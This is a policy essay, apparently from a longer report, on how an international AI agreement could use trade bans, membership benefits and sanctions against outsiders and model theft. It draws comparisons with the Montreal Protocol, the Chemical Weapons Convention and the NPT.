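The Montreal Protocol's import ban takes customers away from states outside the treaty that make ozone-depleting chemicals, and its export ban cuts off supplies to those that need to buy them. The original 1987 text, published by UNEP, applied the export ban only to developing-country parties, but a later change extended it to all parties.

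Parties also had until 1992 to list products that contain CFCs or halons, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Any party that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties. For a country that exported cars or appliances, the product ban threatened far more trade than the ban on the chemicals.

Other products are made with CFCs but do not contain them. Electronics companies, for example, cleaned circuit boards with CFC solvents, which then evaporated. Article 4 gave the parties until 1994 to decide whether they could ban such products too. In 1993 they concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked their technical panel to keep reviewing the question, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. They never adopted the ban. The decision gives no reasons, but a customs officer could hardly tell a board cleaned with CFCs from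 one cleaned with something else.

A non-party can avoid the bans without joining if it submits data and a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and with Article 4 itself. Complying with Article 4 means that it must also apply the bans to other non-parties. A party that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

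Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) counts 198 parties to the protocol, which is universal membership. Of these, 173 have ratified the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs, so the other 25 would count as outsiders if the HFC trade ban started today.

Members of a treaty can also lose trade if they break its rules. In 2025 the parties to the Montreal Protocol suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs because it had broken its limits, the first time they had suspended a member's trade. Under the decision published by UNEP, the suspension lasts until North Korea complies again.

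### The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules

Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts them into three schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar explain the rules for each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
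|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since April 29, 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

Even parties can trade Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance, and the buyer may not pass the chemicals on to a third state.

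The ban on Schedule 2 chemicals began three years after the convention took effect. Until then, parties could sell the chemicals to non-member states that provided end-use certificates. The ban exempts products with low concentrations of the chemicals and consumer goods packaged for personal use, so customs officers do not have to analyze every bottle.

Schedule 3 chemicals are too common in industry for a ban to be practical. Instead, a non-party's government must certify that buyers will use them only for permitted purposes and will not transfer them again. It must also list the types and quantities of chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. A dishonest government could sign a false certificate, but the exporter's government would then have a specific promise to check.

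Enforcement depends on national laws, and many parties were slow to pass them. In 2012, twelve years after the ban began, the OPCW found that only 57 percent of them had full legislation on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties. Rautenbach and Kumar describe another old problem, which is that one country's declared exports often don't match another's declared imports. Some mismatches have mundane causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January.

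The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties as of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Arab News reported that South Sudan once told the OPCW's annual meeting it had almost finished joining and had "no reason to sit on the fence."

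### How a trade ban can change the decision to join

Barrett, who studies self-enforcing treaties, sees the Montreal Protocol's trade ban as the main incentive for countries to join. Without it, a country could leave others to cut ozone-depleting chemicals and still benefit from a healthier ozone layer. The ban means that a country outside the treaty loses more trade each time another country joins.

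A small example shows how this works. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each values its trade in the affected goods at 1 for every partner. Joining costs a country 2, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Without a ban, it gets 9 from trade if it stays out and 7 if it joins, whatever the others do, so nobody joins. With a ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders:

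| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 |

A country benefits from joining once six others have. With fewer members, joining would cut it off from most of its trade. This makes the decision a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which either every country joins or none does. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it. This requirement helped the treaty gain enough members to make joining worthwhile before its trade bans began.

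The tipping point rises with the cost of joining. If joining costs 6, a country waits for eight others to join first. If it costs more than 9, the country stays out even when everyone else has joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, therefore find that linking trade to a shared good "at best" produces a coordination game.

Barrett wrote in 2008 that members of the Montreal Protocol had not had to impose its trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because a ban would also help the countries imposing it, by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. Many other punishments lack this advantage. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for instance, barring a large seller of emission permits from the market would have raised the price for every member that needed to buy them.

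### How much the bans explain

Barrett also acknowledges that conditions for the ozone treaty were unusually favorable. Ozone loss harmed every country, the damage was large, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* emphasizes similar conditions, along with a strong scientific consensus and a danger that was easy to explain. It adds that the expected benefits were large enough to justify acting alone for some influential states. The United States was the most important of these, so it did not need a trade threat to join. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success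 to equity, flexibility and accountability.

These explanations fit the countries that led the negotiations better than those that followed, since a poor country with a growing demand for refrigerators had more reason to wait. In 1990, the year the first import ban began, the parties also created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Both incentives reached the same countries at about the same time, so the membership figures cannot show how much each one contributed.

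There is little direct evidence that the bans led particular states to join. Barrett argues from the treaty's design and its overall success. Rautenbach and Kumar say that the chemical convention's trade rules promoted wider membership, but they don't name a country that joined because of them. Stronger evidence would be government records showing that officials decided to join to protect their exports, or a pattern of exporting countries joining shortly before each ban while similar countries with little trade at risk waited.

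The HFC amendment is a partial test of whether the threat of a trade ban leads states to join a treaty. By July 2026, 173 parties had ratified the amendment, although its trade ban does not start until 2033. The threat may have persuaded some of them, but money and the habit of cooperation under the protocol could also explain why they ratified.

The chemical convention shows more clearly where trade bans fail. Egypt, Israel and North Korea still have not joined, more than 25 years after the Schedule 2 ban. In 2006, Egypt, Israel, Lebanon and Syria all cited the regional conflict as their reason for not joining, according to Dawn's *N Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban*. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. For governments that see a weapon as part of their security, losing access to some industrial chemicals matters little. A government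 that expects a military advantage from superintelligence would probably see a trade ban much the same way.

### World trade law

The main agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) on goods generally forbids bans on imports or exports, and forbids a member to treat some WTO members worse than others. A ban on trade with states outside a treaty can break both rules. Governments can defend such a ban under an exception for measures that protect human life or health, as long as the ban does not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. They can also invoke essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations.

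The first defense is stronger if the ban exempts outside states that follow the treaty's rules anyway. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against the way the United States applied a ban on shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape. They objected in part that the United States had effectively required other governments to copy its program. In 2001 WTO judges accepted a revised version that allowed programs of comparable effectiveness. The Montreal Protocol's exemption similarly makes trade depend on what a state does, whether or not it joins.

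No government has challenged either treaty's bans at the WTO, partly because few states outside the treaties have been in a position to complain. Rautenbach and Kumar note that the chemical convention's stated aim of promoting "free trade in chemicals" fits the purpose of world trade law, but that does not settle whether a ban on trade with Egypt or Israel, both WTO members, would survive a challenge.

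Trade bans on AI would face more opposition. China filed a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to decide national security questions. Renting out chips and selling access to models would fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services, which has exceptions similar to those in its agreement on goods.

The stated reason for a ban would also affect whether the health exception covers it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of AI services, partly to keep outsiders from undercutting members' companies. That sounds like protecting domestic business, which the exception does not cover. Members would have a better case if they could show the foreign services were dangerous in themselves, or that revenue from those services funded dangerous development.

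### Trade bans for AI

An AI agreement could ban members from selling chips to non-member states, renting them cloud computing power, giving them access to AI models or buying their AI services. Of these, only chips pass through customs as physical goods.

| Ban | What members can check | Main cost to members | Outsider most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Shipments and the chips' owners | Lost sales | Middle power |
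| Cloud rental | Customers' accounts, payments and computing use | Lost rent, and identity checks for all customers | Middle power |
| Access to models | Accounts, payments and patterns of questions | Lost subscriptions | States that rely on distillation |
| Imports of AI services | Apps, websites and payments | Users lose cheaper or better services | Rival great power |

Cloud companies can see who pays and how many chips a customer uses, but a state outside the treaty can rent through a front company in a member state. To enforce a ban on cloud rental, members would therefore have to check who owns the companies that hold large accounts. Under a ban, a middle power could not free its own chips for training by renting others for everyday work, but a small state could still run a stolen model on chips at home.

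A ban on outside states' access to frontier models would make distillation harder, though they could still get around it with false accounts and resellers. It would also cut off hospitals, schools and businesses in those states. Some would press their governments to join the treaty, while others would switch to an open model or one from a rival power. A state that had already stolen the best model would lose little from the ban.

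**Imports of AI services.** A member state can order app stores to remove a foreign chatbot and banks to block payments to its owner. A foreign model built into other products would be harder to block. A translation company in a member state, for example, could send its customers' documents to a cheaper model abroad and return the results under its own name. Open models are harder still, because a local company can download one and run it without importing any service. To prevent this, members would have to restrict which models their own companies may host.

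An import ban would hardly affect a small state, which has little to sell. A rival great power could lose access to most of the world's paying customers and the revenue they provide for further development. But that power would also be the most likely to retaliate, and consumers in member states would notice the ban more if the power's models had become better than the members' own.

How well these bans worked would depend heavily on whether the United States and China were both members. Suppose a middle power values American and allied chips, cloud services and models at 8 and Chinese ones at 6, and would lose 4 by joining, apart from any lost trade. If both great powers are members and ban trade with outsiders, joining is worth 10 and staying out is worth nothing. If China stays outside, joining means giving up Chinese supplies and is worth only 4, while staying out is worth 6, so the same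 ban would push the middle power toward China.

Members could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and restrict the most dangerous items most tightly. They could keep frontier weights among themselves and deny outsiders AI chips and large cloud rentals, but let them use weaker models for ordinary business with an end-use certificate. The Montreal Protocol's advance notice of trade bans gave states time to join, but notice of a chip ban would also give them time to stockpile. A chip ban should therefore start at once, while a ban on services could start a year or two later.

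An exemption for non-members that comply would especially help Taiwan, which may be unable to sign the agreement. Members could keep trading with Taiwan if it observed the capability limit, accepted inspections and refused to supply other non-members.

Members that break the limit should face the same trade bans as outsiders. Otherwise, as Barrett warned about climate treaties, a state could join to escape the penalty and then ignore its obligations. He also warned that stronger penalties may lead governments to agree to weaker rules, which for AI could mean a higher capability limit.

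Trade bans work only if outsiders still need the trade. Finke is uncertain whether states with advanced AI and states without it would continue to gain from trading with each other. If an outsider's AI could replace much of what it now imports, a ban would put little pressure on it just when it became most dangerous.

### Products made with a stolen model

Members might also want to ban goods and services that an outsider produces with a stolen model, so that the thief could not profit. If the outsider sold access to the model itself, the developer could put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. Further training would make the two versions less alike, but members would at least have something to test. A ban on such access would resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban on products that contain CFCs.

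Most of what a stolen model produced would be more like the circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. An engineer could use the model to design a car part, find a new drug or write accounting software. Customs officers would have nothing to look for, because the finished product would contain no copy of the model and could have been made by human engineers or with a lawful model. A smaller model trained on the stolen model's answers might reproduce some recognizable patterns from them, but training on a lawful open model's answers could have produced the same patterns.

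Inspecting the producer would not help much either. An inspector checking for ozone-depleting solvents could look for tanks and purchase records at a factory. A company using a stolen model might need only an internet connection to a government data center, and a state outside the treaty would have no reason to let inspectors into that data center.

Members could require exporters in a state outside the treaty to certify that they had not used a stolen model, but could rarely disprove a false statement. They could instead ban whole categories of that state's goods, such as all its software. A ban would be easy to enforce, but it would punish companies that had nothing to do with the theft and deprive members of products they wanted.

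The ozone treaty's parties could safely leave this gap because almost every state soon joined. Near-universal membership might not be enough to protect an AI agreement, because a single outside state with a stolen model could keep selling what it made with the model.

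## Benefits offered to states that join

Members of an agreement can make joining more attractive by offering money, technology, protection or influence. In the earlier model of one government's decision, these benefits raise G, the net gain from joining, as do trade bans, which make it more expensive to stay outside. A government with a higher G can accept a greater risk that spies will steal its best AI model.

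A benefit changes the decision only to the extent that outsiders cannot get it too. Take the government from the earlier example, with G at 10 and harm from theft of 40 inside the agreement and 15 outside it. Joining pays as long as the probability of theft is below 0.40. Now suppose members offer it something worth 5:

| What it could get without joining | G | Joining pays if theft is less likely than |
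|---|---|---|
| None of the benefit | 15 | 0.60 |
| Half of it, or an even chance of getting all of it later | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| Four-fifths of it | 11 | 0.44 |
| All of it | 10 | 0.40 |

An outsider might steal the benefit, buy it from someone else, or wait until members stop insisting on their conditions.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund and delayed schedules

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-destroying chemicals per person a year. Rich countries had to give up nearly all CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

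The delay alone did not satisfy China and India. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators, and they wanted rich countries to pay for the switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and allowed up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans were starting at about the same time, but the fund probably mattered more to these two governments than to most because both had asked for money.

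Only parties qualify for this money, so an outsider cannot get it by waiting. The fund pays for one project or stage at a time, so a country cannot collect it all and then leave. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that approves the spending.

The fund now helps countries cut HFCs under the 2016 Kigali Amendment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country. Almost all parties have met their initial targets, and HFC use in developing countries began to fall in 2023. The first targets were modest, so later ones will be a better test of compliance.

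Donors have to renew the fund every three years. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount up to then, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. For 2027 to 2029, the protocol's technical panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations in Kigali. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that governments approved $695 million. If that figure is right, it is little more than half of the low estimate.

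An AI fund could cheaply support countries without advanced AI companies, because they would mainly need help with monitoring. Compensating a middle power for closing its own frontier laboratories would cost far more. A ten-year delay in complying would also be much riskier for AI than it was for CFCs, because a single state exempt from the capability limit could build the system that the limit exists to prevent, while a poor country's refrigerators did limited damage in that time. Members could safely allow delays only for duties such as setting up a national inspectorate.

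### Peaceful nuclear technology

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most members give up nuclear weapons forever. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. For most members this has meant help with cancer treatment, crop breeding and similar work, since only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants.

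For the treaty's first two decades, states outside it could buy much of the same technology as members. Members gained a clear advantage only in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to require full safeguards. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Given the timing, the new rule may have helped, but both countries had returned to civilian rule and begun inspecting each other's nuclear facilities before then.

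Some of the benefits are still open to outsiders. Pakistan, for example, belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and takes part in its technical aid program.

### The 2008 exemption for India

The suppliers' rule cut off India, another outsider, from most foreign reactors and fuel, and by 2008 its nuclear plants were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. The United States wanted closer ties with India and pressed the other suppliers to make an exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but the group approved the exception by consensus on September 6, 2008.

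India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and follow the group's export rules. It kept its weapons and its military reactors. It has since imported uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and other countries. Critics objected that the imports would free India's own uranium for bombs.

India's exemption from the trade rules made NPT membership less valuable, because a state could now get nuclear trade without giving up nuclear weapons. But members' behavior changed little. None left the treaty over the exemption, and few could have hoped for similar treatment, since they lacked India's huge market and strategic weight. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it, but China built more reactors there anyway, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

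States still outside the treaty learned a more damaging lesson, that India could wait 38 years after the NPT took effect, become too important to ignore and receive the main commercial benefit on its own terms. In return, the suppliers gained inspections at Indian reactors that might otherwise have stayed closed. Members of an AI agreement could be tempted by a similar trade. A large country might refuse the capability limit, build on a stolen model and later offer partial inspections in exchange for chips. Other governments would have a reason to wait too if they expected members to accept. Trading with Taiwan as a non-member would not set this precedent as long as Taiwan observed the whole limit.

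### What an AI agreement could offer

Scher and colleagues modeled the preamble of their 2025 draft agreement partly on the NPT's promise to share peaceful technology. The main benefit of joining is permission to own and operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, which only members could have. Members' companies could keep their data centers, run existing AI services and, with approval, train new models below the limit. The coalition's technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

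The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add access to members' computing clusters for socially beneficial work, technical aid, and help with costs for poorer countries. Other proposals go further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, discusses joint international laboratories and sharing AI resources with states behind the frontier. Belfield proposes a single international agency to share the benefits of AI and carry out inspections.

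| Benefit | How an outsider might get it anyway |
|---|---|
| Supervised chips | Smuggle them, or buy from a chipmaking state outside the agreement |
| Members' computing | Rent it, unless members forbid this |
| Permitted models | Steal or distill them, or download an open model |
| Technical aid | Accept it from a rival power |
| Help with monitoring costs | It has no need to, since outsiders do not have these costs |
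| Security guarantees | Rely on an existing alliance |
| A voice in decisions | Hold out and bargain for concessions |

**Chips and computing.** An offer of chips would appeal most to a middle power that needs a large supply. But it could buy many of those chips today, so members would first have to take away its access and then offer to restore it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that leading states could use new trade controls in this way to force poorer countries into bad deals. The effect on G is the same as offering something new, but the resentment would probably be greater. Access to members' computing adds little if outsiders can rent the same chips, which the draft allows by default. To make access a real benefit, members would have to charge outsiders more or shut them out.

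Under the draft, members can use one another's models only with the owner's permission. Dennis and colleagues also point out that sharing models may be unnecessary if AI spreads through the market anyway. A government would gain little from access to a model only slightly better than one it could download for free. The offer would be worth more if it covered the best models the agreement permits and members withheld them from outsiders.

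**Technical aid.** Many countries need electricity, internet connections and trained people before they can make much use of AI. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. Dennis and colleagues cite 2024 prices at which a leading model cost about $18 to read roughly a million words and write a million more. That was 9 percent of average monthly income in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, measured by GDP per person. They recommend starting with digital infrastructure, which carries little security risk. This aid would persuade a government to join only if countries outside the agreement received less of it.

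**Monitoring costs.** Under the draft, only members of the Executive Council fund the coalition's regular budget, so at first the United States and China would cover all of it. Other members would still have to find and register their own chips within 120 days. Paying for that work would remove a cost of joining but would not give a government a positive reason to do so.

**Security guarantees.** A state cannot get military protection by stealing a model, but few states can offer that protection. The draft offers a narrower guarantee that other members will not act against a member for making or owning supervised chips. A great power could add a defense commitment, but the joining government would have to trust it. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized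 Crimea twenty years later.

States that join would get some say in decisions. Each member would send a representative to the division that classifies restricted research. The Executive Council could invite selected members to its discussions and would invite all of them to a review conference every three years. But members outside the Council could only recommend amendments, and at first only the United States and China could adopt them. Poorer countries have far more influence over the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. A larger council, like the one in the other treaty draft, would make this benefit more attractive.

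Dennis and colleagues think shared benefits could also discourage racing. A state that expects a share of the income and useful technology from AI has less to fear from coming second, and may decide that its own risky program is not worth the money. But sharing the technology itself could narrow a state's gap with the leaders and encourage it to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money carries less of this risk. The difficulty is making promises of money credible, since only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

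### Hosted access and copies of the weights

The owner of a model can share it by answering other members' requests from its own data centers, or by giving them the weights.

| | Hosted access | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where thieves could copy the model | The owner's sites | The owner's and every recipient's sites |
| Owner's control over use | Can monitor, limit or end it | Little once the copy has left |
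| Recipient's independence | Low | High, if it has enough chips |
| What a departing member keeps | The answers it has collected | The whole model |

Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of copying a model from any one site, independently of the others. Over five years, the risk of theft is about 10 percent with one site and 64 percent with ten. Most of the benefit goes to the recipients, while the owner bears the added risk. If the owner will accept at most a 40 percent risk over five years, it should accept an agreement that keeps its model at one site and refuse one that requires copies at ten.

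Hosted access does not prevent distillation. If a million people in a member state each received 4,000 tokens of answers a day, together they would receive 4 billion tokens in one day, the amount Epoch AI considers enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. Their government could collect the answers without sending any suspicious requests. The resulting model would probably be weaker than the original, so this is a smaller loss than handing over the weights.

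Recipients object to hosted access because someone else can switch it off, as Anthropic did with its latest models in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied cyber defenders need both access to restricted AI capabilities and independent control of them. It also proposes schemes to keep national security agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders connected when general access ends. These schemes would help with access, but a state probably needs its own copy of a model to control it independently.

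Hosted access seems the better default for an agreement whose purpose depends on preventing theft. Members could make it more reliable by promising long notice before withdrawing access and by hosting each shared model in two countries, so that neither host could cut off the other members alone. A second host would add one site to secure, while giving every member a copy would add dozens. If a government insisted on having a model on its own territory, members could first require a facility that met their security standard, much as the US diffusion rule tied large chip allocations to security.

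### Joining, building capacity and leaving

A state might join to get the benefits and leave once it had what it needed. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying power reactors, which never arrived. North Korea did not let inspectors apply full safeguards until 1992, and meanwhile it built a plant at Yongbyon to extract plutonium. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. North Korea built most of the capacity itself, so the case shows the danger of late inspections more than the danger of generous aid.

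The safest benefits are those that end when membership does, such as hosted access, yearly payments and votes. Trained engineers and model weights remain useful to a state that leaves. Chips also remain useful for a few years, although the draft's withdrawal terms would require the state to help neutralize its large clusters before leaving.

Chipmaking equipment would be more dangerous than chips in the hands of a departing member. Suppose one state leaves with 10,000 chips and another with a factory that makes 10,000 a year, and 15 percent of chips fail annually. After five years the first has about 4,400 working chips and the second about 37,000. The factory would produce less if it depended on members for parts and materials, but the second state would still have the advantage.

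The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts sales of chipmaking equipment between members more tightly than sales of chips. This makes membership less attractive to a country that wants its own chip industry, but the country would at least know about the restriction before joining. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promised peaceful technology without settling whether that included enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for a power plant or material for a bomb. Its members have argued about this for decades.

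## Sanctions for acquiring or using stolen models

Trade bans and membership benefits treat all outsiders alike, whether or not they have stolen anything. Sanctions can single out the states, companies and people behind a theft, provided members can identify them. No government has publicly imposed sanctions over stolen model weights. The nearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and it took more than four years to get from the first theft to the penalties. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives most of the dates:

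| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploads over 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets to a personal cloud account |
| 2023 | He founds an AI company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer and resigns less than two weeks later |
| March 2024 | US authorities arrest him |
| January 2026 | A jury convicts him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets |
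| October 19, 2026 | The United States sanctions Zhisuan and four entities tied to one of its investors |

### Discovering the theft and naming the thief

A Google employee copied files on the company's own network for almost a year without being detected. A foreign intelligence service would try to leave fewer traces. Even if a company noticed a theft, it might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. Members of an agreement could at least require companies to report suspected thefts.

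Investigators then have to work out who was responsible. They compare the thief's servers, malware and working habits with those of known groups, and intelligence agencies may have sources inside the thief's government. But a thief can imitate another group. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted code that pointed to North Korea.

Proving that a state was involved is harder still. Ding's identity was never in doubt, but a judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The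 State Department imposed its sanctions without waiting for either appeal. Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they are faster but mistakes are more likely.

### Tracing a model to stolen weights

If a suspicious model appears abroad, members have to show where it came from. Research in 2025 and 2026 suggests that this depends mostly on what investigators can examine:

| Evidence available | What it can show |
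|---|---|
| The weights of both models | Common ancestry, often even after a good deal of further training |
| Only the suspect model's answers | A resemblance, which filters or more training can hide |
| A secret mark planted before the theft | Strong evidence of copying, if the mark survives |
| A new model trained on the stolen one's answers | That it learned from similar outputs, but rarely how its makers got them |

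Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a model derived from a stolen one keeps many of the original's statistical patterns. Very long retraining, or rebuilding parts of the network, weakens these patterns. A thief who knows how investigators test for them can also try to defeat the tests, and researchers have removed many planted marks by training a model further or merging it with another.

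Even when investigators have both sets of weights, the result can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI argued from such patterns that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could repeat the comparison. Investigators could not make such a comparison if a government kept a stolen model on a military network.

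American officials have already made claims of this kind about distillation. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft," and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks might show that a model was trained on the outputs of American models, but not that anyone had copied the weights.

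### Choosing targets under US law

The United States has three main tools for punishing foreigners who steal AI technology:

| Tool | Whom it can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | Foreign people and companies that stole US trade secrets, knowingly benefited from the theft or gave it significant support | Cannot block imports of goods |
| Executive Order 13694 (cyber sanctions) | Hackers, and those who knowingly use trade secrets taken by hacking | Harder to apply to an insider who copies files |
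| Entity List | Organizations acting against US security or foreign policy interests | Little effect on those who do not need US technology |

The first of these laws, U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), covers thefts that pose a significant threat to US security or the economy. It applies only to thefts since January 5, 2023, so it covers only the last few months of Ding's uploads. It requires the president to impose at least five of 12 listed penalties on each company he identifies. He must also freeze the US property of each individual he identifies and bar them from the country. The law treats people as acting "knowingly" if they should have known, so a company that used a stolen model without asking obvious questions could be liable. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest if he explains the waiver to Congress within 15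 days. The law expires in January 2030.

The government first used the law in February 2026, more than three years after it took effect. An executive at an American defense contractor had sold eight components of hacking tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, and that the Treasury added cyber sanctions. This precedent matters for model weights because a state might buy a stolen copy from a criminal instead of breaking into a laboratory itself.

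The Ding sanctions also covered funds of MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program that had given Ding's company, Zhisuan, seed money in return for a stake. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), shows that the government froze the funds' property, cut them off from dollar banking, and banned large loans to them and significant American investment in them. Investors need banks and foreign partners, so these penalties could make them more careful about whom they fund, but an intelligence service has little to lose from the same measures.

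Exporters need a license to send American goods or technology to a company on the Entity List. This could hurt an AI laboratory that depends on buying Nvidia chips legally.

### Bills and measures against distillation

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection, according to the Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models. It is unclear whether the full House has passed it. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (虎嗅网, 2026) reported in July that it had, but 何's report later that month mentioned only committee approval. The bill is not law, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Washington to pass it in mid-November.

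Critics object that the bill relies too heavily on whether a company broke a developer's terms of service, which are private contracts that the developer can change at any time. The bill would also create a public list of attackers, which might rest largely on AI companies' accusations against their competitors. 何 reports proposals to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Fedasiuk similarly argues that Washington should punish industrial-scale fraud but not ordinary distillation.

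A second bill, introduced in October with bipartisan support, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026). A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends imposing consequences for illicit extraction and working with allies.

The executive branch has been slow to act on its accusations. On July 22 the White House said that Moonshot AI had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). As of mid-October, the government had still not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

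Companies that resell access to American models may be easier targets. They need foreign accounts, and some advertise openly on GitHub and Telegram. Feldman and two co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. New resellers could replace any that were shut down, but each disruption would make distillation a little slower and more expensive.

### Espionage and outsiders in international law

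An American court can punish a spy under American law even if the spy's government has not broken international law. No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and most governments practice it. Particular methods can be unlawful, such as when agents secretly enter a country and violate its sovereignty, or when diplomats abuse their status by spying. Governments disagree about whether hacking into a foreign computer only to copy data is a violation. WTO rules require members to protect trade secrets in their own legal systems, but few lawyers read them as a clear ban on state espionage abroad.

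An agreement on capability limits could forbid only its members from stealing models, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. For the same reason, a non-member state that trains a model past the capability limit would not breach the agreement.

Members can still respond to a theft without proving that the other state did anything unlawful. Any government may refuse visas to another state's citizens, end aid to it or stop buying its goods, unless another treaty obliges it to continue. Harsher measures that would normally break an obligation, such as seizing the state's assets, generally require that the state broke international law first. Members would have a stronger legal case for these measures if states outside the agreement signed a separate promise not to steal models, even if they refused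 the capability limit.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state, including states outside the agreement. But any of its five permanent members can veto them, so the Council could not sanction a permanent member for stealing a model, or any other thief that a permanent member protected.

### Agreeing on sanctions and on when to lift them

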